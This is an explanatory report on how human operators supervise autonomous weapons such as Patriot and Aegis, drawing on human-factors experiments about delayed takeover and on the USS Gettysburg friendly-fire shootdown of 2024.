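# How human operators decide under time pressure when autonomous weapons behave unexpectedly

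## What does the operator of an autonomous weapon do, and what counts as unexpected behaviour?

An autonomous weapon is one that can pick out a target and fire at it without a person approving that particular shot. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, mostly to defend ships and bases against missiles and aircraft that arrive too fast for a crew to handle each one by hand. A person usually supervises the weapon and can stop it, but may have only seconds to notice a problem, understand it and act. Accident investigators and researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, examine how well people manage this.

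### What makes a weapon autonomous

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". Selecting a target means identifying it for attack, and engaging it means firing at it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the definition depends mainly on the person's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. Even a missile with a very advanced seeker is only semi-autonomous if it flies at an aircraft that a pilot chose for it. The Department considers an operator to have selected a target when they pick out one particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not when they set the weapon to attack any tank of a certain model.

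Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning they can fire unaided but are designed to let the operator end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. People often describe the operator as "in the loop" (semi-autonomous weapons), "on the loop" (supervised weapons) or "out of the loop" (weapons where nobody steps in).

The 2023 directive, which replaced one from 2012, is due for an update. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks that a rapid update would pose to American and allied forces. In July Tan (2026) complained in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The deadline fell in early September, but in October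 the Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* still gave the 2023 wording as the American definition.

In *Defining Autonomy*, two analysts at CSIS, a Washington think tank, argue that the update should widen the term "weapon system" to include software that assigns targets to many drones at once. Someone watching a screen at headquarters, far from any launcher, would then be supervising an autonomous weapon too.

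### The weapons in service

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to legislate on the subject, listed four long-serving examples in an April 2026 paper. Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles. Aegis does similar work from warships. Phalanx is a radar-directed gun that shoots at missiles that have got past a ship's other defences. Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area until its sensor finds a target to dive on. Harpy's targets are enemy radars.

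The Department of Defense requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before they enter service. It requires neither approval for operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attack and that fire at objects, not people. The exemption makes military sense, but the exempt weapons are often the ones whose supervisors have the least time to decide.

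Attack drones are the newest group, and many still need a lot of people. CSIS counts three to six for a single small drone on a strike in Ukraine, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer for the payload and a commander who decides whether to strike. Software commonly takes over for the final seconds, after the operator has picked a target, and holds the aim even if jamming has cut the radio link. The Hindustan Times reports that in tests in September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry required drones to lock on to a moving vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers that distance in 18 seconds. The American directive would class such a drone as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target. Other drones let the software choose the target.

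### A Patriot crew at work

Patriot has been in service since 1984. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an insider's account of it by a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had more than 35 years' experience with Patriot and other air defence systems. A Patriot crew works in an engagement control station. A battalion headquarters coordinates several of these stations, and an air force authority above it grants permission to engage. The work on a single object runs roughly as follows.

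1. The radar detects the object, and the computer opens a track, a running record of where the object is and how it is moving.
2. The computer classifies the track, for example as an aircraft, a cruise missile or a ballistic missile.
3. The crew works out whose it is. They use information that the radar cannot supply, such as flight plans, and identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that queries an aircraft electronically and recognises a coded friendly reply.
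4. The crew judges whether the object is hostile and whether the rules of engagement permit an attack. These are orders that state when, against what and on whose authority a unit may use force.
5. The operator or the computer makes the decision to fire, depending on the mode.
6. A launcher fires, and the missile steers towards the target.
7. The operator can still abort the missile in flight.

Patriot's two modes differ most at step 5. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. If a crew is still unsure whose aircraft it is looking at, waiting lets a possible attacker come closer in semi-automatic mode but lets the system launch a missile in automatic mode.

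Steps 3 and 4 also suffer. Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that it is close to all-or-nothing, because operators have few chances to influence an engagement while it runs. The crew may have information that the computer lacks, but they can use it only by halting the launch in time or aborting afterwards.

This goes back to when engineers adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone gave the go-ahead, Safeguard's computer handled most of the battle, which was a tolerable risk in a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the air is more cluttered and a wrong identification is much more likely. The Army at first told units not to use automatic mode at all. But engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to take part in every step, so crews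 switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds in the Gulf War of 1991. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 by mistake. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode a decade earlier, so his account partly vindicates his own warning, though the Army did ask his laboratory to assess what had happened.

Hawley also uses "autonomous" differently from the Pentagon. Under the directive, Patriot counts as an autonomous weapon when it runs in automatic mode, supervised or not. Hawley reserves "autonomy" for systems in which nobody can intervene, and calls a closely automated but supervised system "near-autonomous".

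### Watching instead of doing

When the weapon is in automatic mode, its operator exercises supervisory control, which means the machine runs the process while a person sets goals, watches and steps in when needed. The operator works from a computer's reports on the status of the radar and missiles, and does not handle either directly. For most of a shift very little happens. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, then the home of Army air defence, described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

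"On the loop" is a loose description, because machines take over some parts of a job and leave others to people. Researchers therefore speak of the degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does, from gathering information to acting. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) shows how unevenly automation can spread within a single weapon. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers by itself, but a person does the targeting. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets with motion detectors, but a person has to fire. Patriot's radar tracks and classifies objects in both modes, and switching modes mainly shifts the decision to fire between the operator and the machine.

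To supervise an autonomous weapon, the operator must perceive what is happening, understand what it means and foresee what comes next. Researchers call this situation awareness and treat these as three levels, each of which depends on the one before. For example, a Patriot operator might notice a new track that is heading for the battery and gives no IFF reply (perception). The operator might then remember that friendly aircraft left on a raid an hour ago, see that the track lies on their route home, and conclude that this is probably one of them with broken IFF equipment (understanding). Finally, the operator might realise that the aircraft will soon meet the computer's conditions for an attack and that the system, which is in automatic mode, will then fire (foresight).

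An operator who sees an aircraft and identifies it correctly can still lose it by forgetting which mode the system is in. Situation awareness therefore has to include the state of the operator's own weapon as well as the aircraft in the sky.

### Where unexpected behaviour comes from

A weapon behaves unexpectedly when it does something its operator did not predict, or fails to do something the operator expected, whether or not anything is broken. This depends on what the operator believed as much as on what the machine did, so the same launch might surprise a new operator but not an experienced one.

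The Department of Defense has no exact equivalent. Its very broad term "failure" covers malfunctions, coding errors, human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations, and even a loss of function that is only perceived. Another term, "unintended engagement", means force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Unexpected behaviour can lead to an unintended engagement, but it also includes a gun not firing at an incoming missile.

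Classifying unexpected behaviour by its cause is more useful to the operator. The simplest cause is a fault, such as a stuck relay that keeps a ship's gun firing after the crew has commanded it to stop.

A weapon can also work exactly as designed and still do something the operator did not foresee. Say an operator launches a loitering munition to find and destroy enemy radars, unaware that a civilian airport lies inside the search area. The airport's radar fits the target description, so the munition dives on it. Hawley describes a related problem with Patriot, whose algorithms he calls "brittle" because they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The operators have to handle those, if they have the time and expertise.

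A system can also behave unexpectedly by correctly processing false input. For example, an enemy transmitter may send delayed copies of a radar's pulses back to it. The computer correctly calculates the track these echoes imply, and the system fires at an aircraft that does not exist. False input can also arise without an enemy, as when electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track just before the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003.

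These may look the same on a screen for the first few seconds, but they call for different responses. Restarting the system might clear a fault, but it wouldn't help in the airport case. If the input is false, the operator needs a second source, such as another unit's radar or a voice on the radio, because the weapon's own displays may all show the same false picture.

Machine learning makes unexpected behaviour harder to classify. Patriot and Aegis run on rules that engineers wrote, and Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that engineers can trace afterwards why a given input led to a given output. A trained model has no such list of rules, and its accuracy can drop without warning when conditions differ from its training data. The group gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do badly over Russia or Germany. Such a model is running as built,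 so its errors count as unforeseen design, not faults, even though its makers may have foreseen them no better than the operator did. The Pentagon's directive requires testers to look for unanticipated behaviour and programmers to be able to correct it quickly, though a correction helps later crews more than the crew that discovers the problem.

### What the operator can still do

The directive requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to show operators its status and to have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The means of intervention vary by weapon, and each has drawbacks.

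In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the operator can hold fire by not authorising the shot, but in automatic mode the operator has to halt the engagement. Crews can also put their launchers on standby, which keeps the system in automatic mode but prevents it from firing until someone returns a launcher to ready. Hawley believes that commanders adopted this practice in 2003 because they wanted a second look before each engagement.

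The operator can switch the weapon from automatic to semi-automatic mode, so that a person decides whether to fire at each subsequent target, though that person may be too slow to stop a ballistic missile.

An operator can abort a missile in flight only if the missile can receive the command, as it can with Patriot. The operator of a gun cannot recall shells after firing.

Last, the operator can cut the power. This is the crudest method and perhaps the only one left when a weapon no longer responds to commands. If the incoming missile turns out to be real, cutting the power leaves the people the weapon was protecting exposed to it. Holding fire does the same to a lesser degree. The Department of Defense openly accepts this trade-off. It aims to reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job, and it rules out minimising the risk by never firing.

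Some weapons allow none of these things after launch. A drone that flies without a radio link, as some Russian attack drones now do, cannot receive an order to stop, so its operator's last chance to intervene is before launch. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its operators intended must break off or obtain further input from them. Without a link, it can only break off, and it can do so only if its software detects that something is wrong.

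## How long does it take a person to step in when automation fails?

An operator who is able to stop a weapon may still act too late. In driving simulators, people take back control within a second or two when the car clearly starts to leave the road. In simulated air traffic control, people have to notice on a busy screen that the automation has failed to do something, and changing the automation's design can alone add 12 seconds or more to their response time.

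### From noticing to stopping

Suppose a Patriot system in automatic mode starts to engage a friendly aircraft on its way home. The operator has to notice the engagement, work out that the aircraft is probably friendly, choose how to stop the attack, enter the command and wait for the system to carry it out. Together, these five steps have to fit between the first sign of trouble and the last moment when a command can still prevent the damage.

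An operator can save time by holding fire first and diagnosing the problem afterwards, if holding fire does little harm. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, recommended automatic shutdown for industrial processes that are simple and cheap to shut down. The difficult cases were processes that nobody can simply stop, such as an aircraft in flight. A ship under missile attack cannot simply stop firing either.

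Experimenters seldom time all five steps. They usually stop timing when the person pulls a lever or gives an instruction, so published response times leave out the time the machine then takes to respond.

The machine can also use up much of the available time before it gives a person anything to notice. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona hit a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) reports that the car's software took 6 seconds to recognise the pedestrian and determined that it had to brake hard only 1.3 seconds before the collision. A driver who waited for a cue from the software would have had at most 1.3 seconds to respond.

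### Why watching makes people slower

When automation fails, people who have been watching it respond more slowly and less well than people who have been doing the task themselves. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described it in process plants, where operators had gone from adjusting valves and temperatures to watching a computer do it.

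Taking over is hard partly because skills fade without practice. A practised operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while an unpractised one overshoots and then can't tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own correction. Operators also need time to build a mental picture of the process, which includes predictions about what it will do and decisions about what to do next. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time and acts on very little information.

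Citing experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Even an attentive operator cannot check a fast computer's decisions one by one, and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. A Patriot operator, for example, cannot redo the computer's classification of a track, but can ask whether it makes sense for a missile to come from that direction.

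Bainbridge concluded that failures which develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. This advice is hard to apply to air defence, where the weapon is itself the fast automatic response and the person is there in case it goes wrong.

In 1995 Endsley and Kiris tested the out-of-the-loop problem by giving people a navigation task and help from an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions. When the system failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. The researchers mostly blamed a shift from active to passive processing, since a person who watches a decision takes in less than one who makes it. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* compares the operator to a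 reader who understands less of the page because their mind has wandered.

### More automation, harder recovery

People also tend to take over less well when the machine had been doing more of the task. A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions from least to most automated and scored how consistently performance changed along the ranking, from −1 (always fell) to 1 (always rose). The average score was 0.51 for routine work, while the automation was functioning, and −0.34 for return-to-manual performance, which is how quickly and correctly a person does the task after automation fails to do it. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased.

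This pattern is usually called the lumberjack effect: "the higher the trees, the harder they fall" (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*).

Return-to-manual performance fell most steeply when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. The figure for this change was −0.90, but it is based on at most six experiments. A Patriot crew makes a change close to this one when it switches the system from semi-automatic to automatic mode.

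*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a similar result from an experiment with simulated weapon release. The computer either did everything or only located and identified the target, leaving the pilot to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they controlled the release. The paper therefore recommends that pilots keep that control, although a faster response on a monitoring task doesn't show that they would be better at stopping a bad shot.

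Jamieson and Skraaning have reservations about using experiments to predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that their behavior can't be deduced from their parts. On this view, a weapon designer can use the meta-analysis to learn what to look out for, but not to predict how many seconds an operator will need.

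### An experiment with 204 students

Griffiths and colleagues measured, in seconds, the delay caused by extra automation. Their 204 undergraduates at the University of Western Australia each managed a simulated sector of airspace for three half-hour sessions, typically with about eight aircraft in it at once. The students accepted aircraft into the sector, handed them over on the way out and prevented conflicts, which were pairs of aircraft that would otherwise come within five nautical miles of each other while less than 1,000 feet apart in height. All the students had first practised the job by hand for half an hour.

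Half of the students then worked with a lower degree of automation, which coloured every pair of aircraft flying at the same altitude on converging paths. The students judged which of these pairs would come too close and intervened. The other half had automation that found the conflicts and resolved them by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Each student faced 30 conflicts, and the automation missed six of them without warning. An alarm sounded only after the two aircraft had come too close.

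Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that the automation missed. The two groups did not reliably differ in how many of these conflicts they resolved. The students with less automation also raised more false alarms, stepping in when pairs would have passed safely. In air defence, the equivalent mistake could be to halt an engagement against a real missile, so the faster response with less automation also has a drawback.

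The researchers also tested whether an operator's state predicts a failure to step in. Every three minutes they paused the simulation and had the students rate their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement on a scale of 1 to 10. For each point by which workload rose above a student's own average, the odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75, and for fatigue the factor was 1.40. Students who were generally more tired than the others also did worse. Each extra point of trust raised the odds by a factor of 1.36, perhaps because students who trusted the automation more had learned when they could rely on it.

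None of these ratings predicted how fast the students responded when both groups were analyzed together, but some were linked to response time within a single group. Under the lower degree of automation, each extra point of workload was associated with a response 5.76 seconds slower. Under the higher degree, each point of engagement above average was associated with a response 3.39 seconds faster.

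These findings about operator state are shaky, because several of the same group's earlier findings did not replicate. In 2022 the group tested 102 students with the higher degree of automation. Each one-point rise in trust slowed students by 9.79 seconds, particularly those who already trusted the automation most. Each one-point rise in fatigue made the least tired students 5.24 seconds faster, and workload had no effect. In 2025, with the same automation, the trust and fatigue effects did not appear, and higher workload led students to miss more conflicts. The 2025 students reported more fatigue and workload, which may explain part of the change.

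A commander therefore can't yet use an operator's own account of how tired or trusting they feel to predict how fast they will react. The 12-second difference is better supported because it agrees with earlier research. But the study did not measure situation awareness, so it could not show that losing it caused the delay.

### When automation fails only once

Less automation does not always make recovery easier. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people a similar air traffic task in which the automation failed only once. Some participants had highlighting, some had automatic resolution and some had both.

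When automatic resolution failed but highlighting still worked, participants noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had only automatic resolution, and their miss rate was 8 percentage points lower. But when highlighting failed, people who had only highlighting had a miss rate 42 percentage points higher than people who had only automatic resolution. When people had both aids and both failed, their miss rate was 15 points higher than with automatic resolution alone.

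Participants had apparently come to look only at highlighted aircraft. In the Griffiths experiment the highlighting also failed, but six times, and those students caught about as many missed conflicts as the other group. Repeated failures may have taught them to check the aircraft that weren't highlighted. A weapon crew whose system almost never fails doesn't get that experience. If the computer doesn't mark an incoming missile as a threat, an operator who looks only at marked tracks may never see it. Semi-automatic mode offers no protection in this case because the system never prompts the operator to decide whether to fire.

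Operators' expectations also affect how well they detect a failure. Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, told participants how reliable the automation would be, and sometimes that its reliability would vary. Participants' trust grew as the session went on without a failure. They detected the single failure better when it came at a time their instructions had led them to expect low reliability. By the same reasoning, a crew that knows an enemy is jamming its radar should be more likely to spot the false track than a crew that has had no warning.

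### Silent failures in cars

Driving researchers distinguish planned takeovers, in which the car asks the driver to take control, from silent failures, in which it gives no alert. Silent failures are closer to the case of a weapon that attacks the wrong target and gives its operator no sign of an error. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) reports that drivers in laboratory studies respond to silent failures in about 1 to 2 seconds when the need to steer is urgent and obvious. Their steering can take considerably longer to settle.

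Many failures are less obvious. In their own experiment, Mole and colleagues had an automated car follow a bend in a simulator and then added a steering error, so that the car drifted towards the edge of the road. They varied how quickly it drifted and recorded how much time the driver had left on taking over. The average fitted a straight line:

time left at takeover = 0.33 + 0.36 × time available at the start (in seconds)

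If the car would leave the road 4.7 seconds after the failure, the formula gives a response time of about 2.7 seconds, leaving about 2.0 seconds to spare. Each extra second of available time made drivers respond 0.64 seconds later, so it added only 0.36 seconds to their safety margin. One explanation is that people accumulate small signs of error until they have enough to act on, which takes longer when the car drifts slowly. If weapon operators behave the same way, which these data cannot show, ten more seconds of available time would add less than four seconds to their safety margin.

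Drivers also had to count target letters they heard while supervising the car. The extra mental load cut the safety margin by only about 0.1 seconds, but it made response timing roughly 10% more variable and steering corrections about 12% weaker. Earlier studies of planned takeovers also generally found that mental load slowed responses, though tasks that involved only listening made little difference.

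About 61% of the spread in the predicted safety margins came from the same driver responding differently from one trial to the next, and about 35% came from differences between drivers. Selecting quick operators would therefore remove only the smaller part of the uncertainty.

Drivers left the road in only 0.25% of trials. But they knew what to look for, because each 15-second trial contained a steering error, though sometimes a negligible one. Mole and colleagues used the results to simulate plausible failures outside the laboratory and predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes.

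Drivers also have little to diagnose when a car drifts, because they can see the edge of the road coming closer. On an air defence screen, an engagement of a friendly aircraft can look exactly like an engagement of an enemy one, so the operator may spend most of the available time working out whether something is wrong. One to two seconds is therefore best read as a lower limit for the weapon operator.

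### Long waits and several vehicles

Recent experiments on vigilance, the ability to stay alert and attentive, have produced more mixed results than Bainbridge's half-hour limit suggests. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) had 12 volunteers supervise a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes. The volunteers watched for significant changes in speed, altitude, heading and flaps, and judged whether each change followed a rule. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart.

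The longer the volunteers had waited, the more slowly they responded. The effect was small: they took about a quarter of a second longer after the longest wait than after the shortest, and they were no less accurate. They did not slow down over the 90 minutes, although they blinked more often and for longer, which suggests they were getting less alert. A break halfway through may have helped.

The researchers then tried to predict slow responses from eye movements in the seconds before each change. Their predictions were right at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which is far too unreliable to warn a commander that an operator has stopped paying attention.

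*Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants* (2024) likewise links heavy automation to lower awareness in armoured vehicle crews, partly on the evidence that participants' eyelids opened less. But the same paper reports narrower eyelid opening alongside better awareness when participants got cues through two senses instead of one, so eyelid opening is hard to interpret. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, also describe mixed findings on car drivers' workload and how often they look away from the road. None of these experiments came close to reproducing the day-long boredom that General Vane described.

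An operator who supervises several vehicles must also find the one that needs help. Mutzenich and colleagues expect one remote controller to look after a fleet of driverless cars, because a controller for every car would be uneconomical, and the same pressure applies to drones. Automation can help with the routine part of this work. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, an experiment with teams of several machines, people correctly identified fewer targets under manual control than in "consent" and "veto" modes, which resemble Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes.

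There is less evidence on what happens when one vehicle in a group goes wrong. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared ground vehicles with drones. Its 18 participants watched a vehicle travel by itself until up to three others rushed at it from about 50 metres away at 15 metres a second, a little over three seconds from collision. Danger could come from eight positions around the ground vehicle and from 14 around the drone, including above and below. Participants rated their awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone, which suggests that drones are harder to watch than ground vehicles. But they supervised one vehicle at a time, and the researchers collected ratings, not response times, so the study can't show how much longer an operator supervising ten drones would take to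 save one.

### Startle and surprise

An unexpected event can also disrupt the thinking a person needs to respond to it. Aviation researchers distinguish startle from surprise. Startle is a response to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. It begins with a reflex, such as a blink or a flinch, within about a tenth of a second, and a stress response follows if the threat persists. Surprise is a response to an event that doesn't fit what the person expected, and finding a new explanation takes mental effort. A wrong symbol on a quiet screen might surprise a weapon operator without startling them, while the roar of an unexpected launch might do both.

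In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) put 26 professional pilots through eight flights in a moving simulator to separate the effects of startle and surprise. The events included an engine failure, a lightning strike, a blank display and shifting cargo. While flying, the pilots heard numbers over a headset and clicked a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. Their click speed gave a rough measure of how much attention they had left over from flying. After each flight, the pilots rated how startled and how surprised they had been.

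Each one-point increase in startle on a five-point scale slowed the clicks by 49 milliseconds. Surprise had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for startle and differences between the flights. Across the eight flights, clicks were slower for more surprising events, but those events were generally also more startling.

A delay of 49 milliseconds would hardly matter to a weapon crew, but having to act seems to slow people down more. After the engine failure, pilots clicked about a quarter of a second more slowly than in a normal take-off and got many more answers wrong. In the three flights that required them to correct the aircraft by hand, the disruption lasted for all 28 seconds measured. It soon passed after the lightning strike and the blank display, which required no correction. A weapon operator who has just stepped in may therefore respond more slowly to any new problem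 in the next half a minute or so. More experienced pilots slowed down less. All the pilots knew they were in a simulator, and a real emergency would probably startle them more.

Other evidence shows a larger effect. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* describes an experiment by Casner and colleagues, who confronted 18 pilots with a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded later and followed the correct procedures less well when the event came as a surprise. The review adds that startle may account for some of this. Unexpected events seem to slow people down, but researchers have not settled how much of the delay comes from surprise itself.

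### How many operators would act in time?

The average response time is little help in judging safety unless we also know how widely response times vary and how long the operator has to step in. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose operators' response times follow a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. This is a reasonable shape for response times, since most people respond fairly quickly and a few take very long. Let the median be 12 seconds, so that half of operators are faster, and let the standard deviation of the logarithms be 0.5. If the operator has 20 seconds, the share who act in time is

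Φ((ln 20 − ln 12) / 0.5) = Φ(1.02) ≈ 85%

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Now let the median rise to 24 seconds, perhaps because the operator has been watching highly automated equipment. The share becomes

Φ((ln 20 − ln 24) / 0.5) = Φ(−0.36) ≈ 36%

Twelve extra seconds, about the gap that Griffiths and colleagues measured, cut the share by more than half. How much the delay matters depends on the length of the window:

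| Time available | Act in time if the median is 12 s | Act in time if the median is 24 s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 36% | 4% |
| 20 s | 85% | 36% |
| 30 s | 97% | 67% |
| 40 s | 99% | 85% |

If the weapon takes 4 seconds to respond to a command, the operator has only 16 of the 20 seconds to step in. With a median response time of 12 seconds, the share of operators who step in in time then falls from 85% to 72%. If there is no such delay but one operator in ten never notices the problem, the share falls from 85% to 76%.

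Making operators more consistent helps only if they are usually quick enough already. When the median response time is 12 seconds, halving the standard deviation to 0.25 raises the share who beat the deadline from 85% to 98%. When the median is 24 seconds, the same change lowers the share from 36% to 23%, because fewer operators are then far enough below the median to beat the deadline.

### Rare failures in combat

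Nobody can yet do this calculation with real numbers for a weapon crew. In the Griffiths experiment the automation missed one conflict in five, and the drivers in the Mole experiment faced an error in every trial. A Patriot or Phalanx crew may go through an entire deployment without seeing its system choose a wrong target. Bowden's single-failure experiments come closer to those conditions, but the failure followed a laboratory session rather than months of reliable service.

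Frequent failures in experiments keep participants alert, so response times are probably shorter in the laboratory than in the field. But students lack the skill of a trained crew and may respond more slowly. There is no reason to think these two errors cancel out. The few experiments with experts in the 2014 meta-analysis showed the same trade-off between routine work and recovery as those with students. This makes it more likely that heavy automation slows weapon crews too, but it doesn't show by how many seconds.

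Trained military operators are hard to get for research. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025) describes tests of operators who searched for undersea threats with the help of automatic cues after about 24 hours awake. The operators were available only during a limited training period, so the researchers could not also test them without the cues when tired, and had to compare the results with those of an earlier study.

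The stakes also differ. Griffiths and colleagues paid their students a bonus of 5 to 20 Australian dollars for good performance and sounded an alarm when a student wrongly stepped in. A weapon operator who wrongly halts an engagement may let a missile through to their own ship. Fear of that mistake might make the operator take longer to diagnose the problem or more willing to go along with the machine, and either would reduce the friendly aircraft's chance of surviving.

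## What do commanders do when they suddenly lose track of the situation?

Commanders who lose track of events often don't realise it, so they act on what they believe is happening. The crews of two American warships, USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in 2024, were confident they knew what was approaching, so they shot down aircraft that posed no threat. Both ships carried the Aegis combat system, but a person decided to fire each time. The cases still matter for autonomous weapons because an officer deciding whether to stop one also needs to know what is in the sky.

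### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The cruiser Gettysburg ran air defence for the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts, which had gone to the Red Sea to fight the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the cruiser and the carrier had operated together on only seven of the previous 45 days, and that a shortage of fuel ships had cut a joint exercise from ten days to two. The Gettysburg also took no part in planning the air strikes of 21 December.

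The Navy released a redacted version of its 152-page investigation in December 2025. The timeline below comes mainly from Marine Corps Times. Times are in UTC, so it was already 22 December in the Red Sea when the ship fired.

- About 5 pm: The strike group launches its attack on Yemen. The Gettysburg's watch team does not properly understand when the jets will leave or how they will return.
- 6 pm to just after 9 pm: Link 16, the network through which ships and jets share their positions, stops working.
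- During the evening: The Houthis respond sooner than the crew expected. Commanders reassign some strike jets to defend the ships, which surprises the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, and he calls his superiors to voice concern.
- Shortly before 11.25 pm: The jets return as a new watch takes over in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship. A helicopter landing on the Gettysburg limits its main radar, and a radar aircraft overhead has faults of its own. The crew believes that all friendly aircraft have landed. Two approaching F/A-18s appear on its screens as "unknown".
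- 11.25 to 11.26 pm: The Gettysburg fires one missile at each jet. The first hits after both crew members have ejected. The second passes one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The ship targets a third jet but does not fire at it.
- 11.25 to about 11.30 pm: The strike group's lawyer notices friendly symbols on what the group had taken for an enemy missile. A voice on the radio says "Stop shooting at us". The battle watch captain, apparently an officer on the strike group's staff, gives no order to cease fire, hold fire or break off an engagement for almost five minutes.

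The ship's IFF should have identified the jets as friendly, but it had been failing for weeks. CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank that studies air power, reports that the watch officer's logbook recorded an average of eleven faults a day in the week before the shootdown, with five more in the last five hours. The crew did not report them to the strike group, although standing orders required every ship to have working IFF. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the operators who had just come on watch did not know about the malfunction.

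A missing IFF reply therefore meant less than the new watch thought. To see how much less, take some invented numbers. Suppose that a track is equally likely to be a missile or a friendly jet, that missiles never reply, and that working equipment misses 2% of friendly replies. The chance that a track with no reply is friendly is then

0.02 / (0.02 + 1) ≈ 2%

If the equipment misses half of all friendly replies, the chance rises to

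0.5 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 33%

Now suppose the crew also thinks that nearly all friendly jets have landed, and so puts the chance of a friendly jet at only 5% before checking IFF. Even if it knows about the fault, the chance after a missing reply is only

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95) ≈ 3%

The new watch might therefore have needed to hear about both the IFF fault and the jets still in the air.

### Why nobody corrected the captain

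The investigators concluded that Hodges had low situation awareness and that his team in the combat information centre could not help him regain it. The crew had reached only the first of the three levels of situation awareness, because they perceived the tracks but misunderstood what they were.

The investigators found that people on watch across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They failed to provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up, and persisting, when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. The investigators also thought the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot.

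That would have been hard to do, because the ship fired the two missiles about a minute apart at most. In that time the admiral would have had to learn of the first engagement, doubt it and get an order through to the cruiser. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that there were calls to cease fire, but the crew ignored them or didn't hear them. An order from the battle watch captain might also have come too late for the second jet. But for several minutes nobody on the staff gave the order that would have protected the third jet and any others still in the air.

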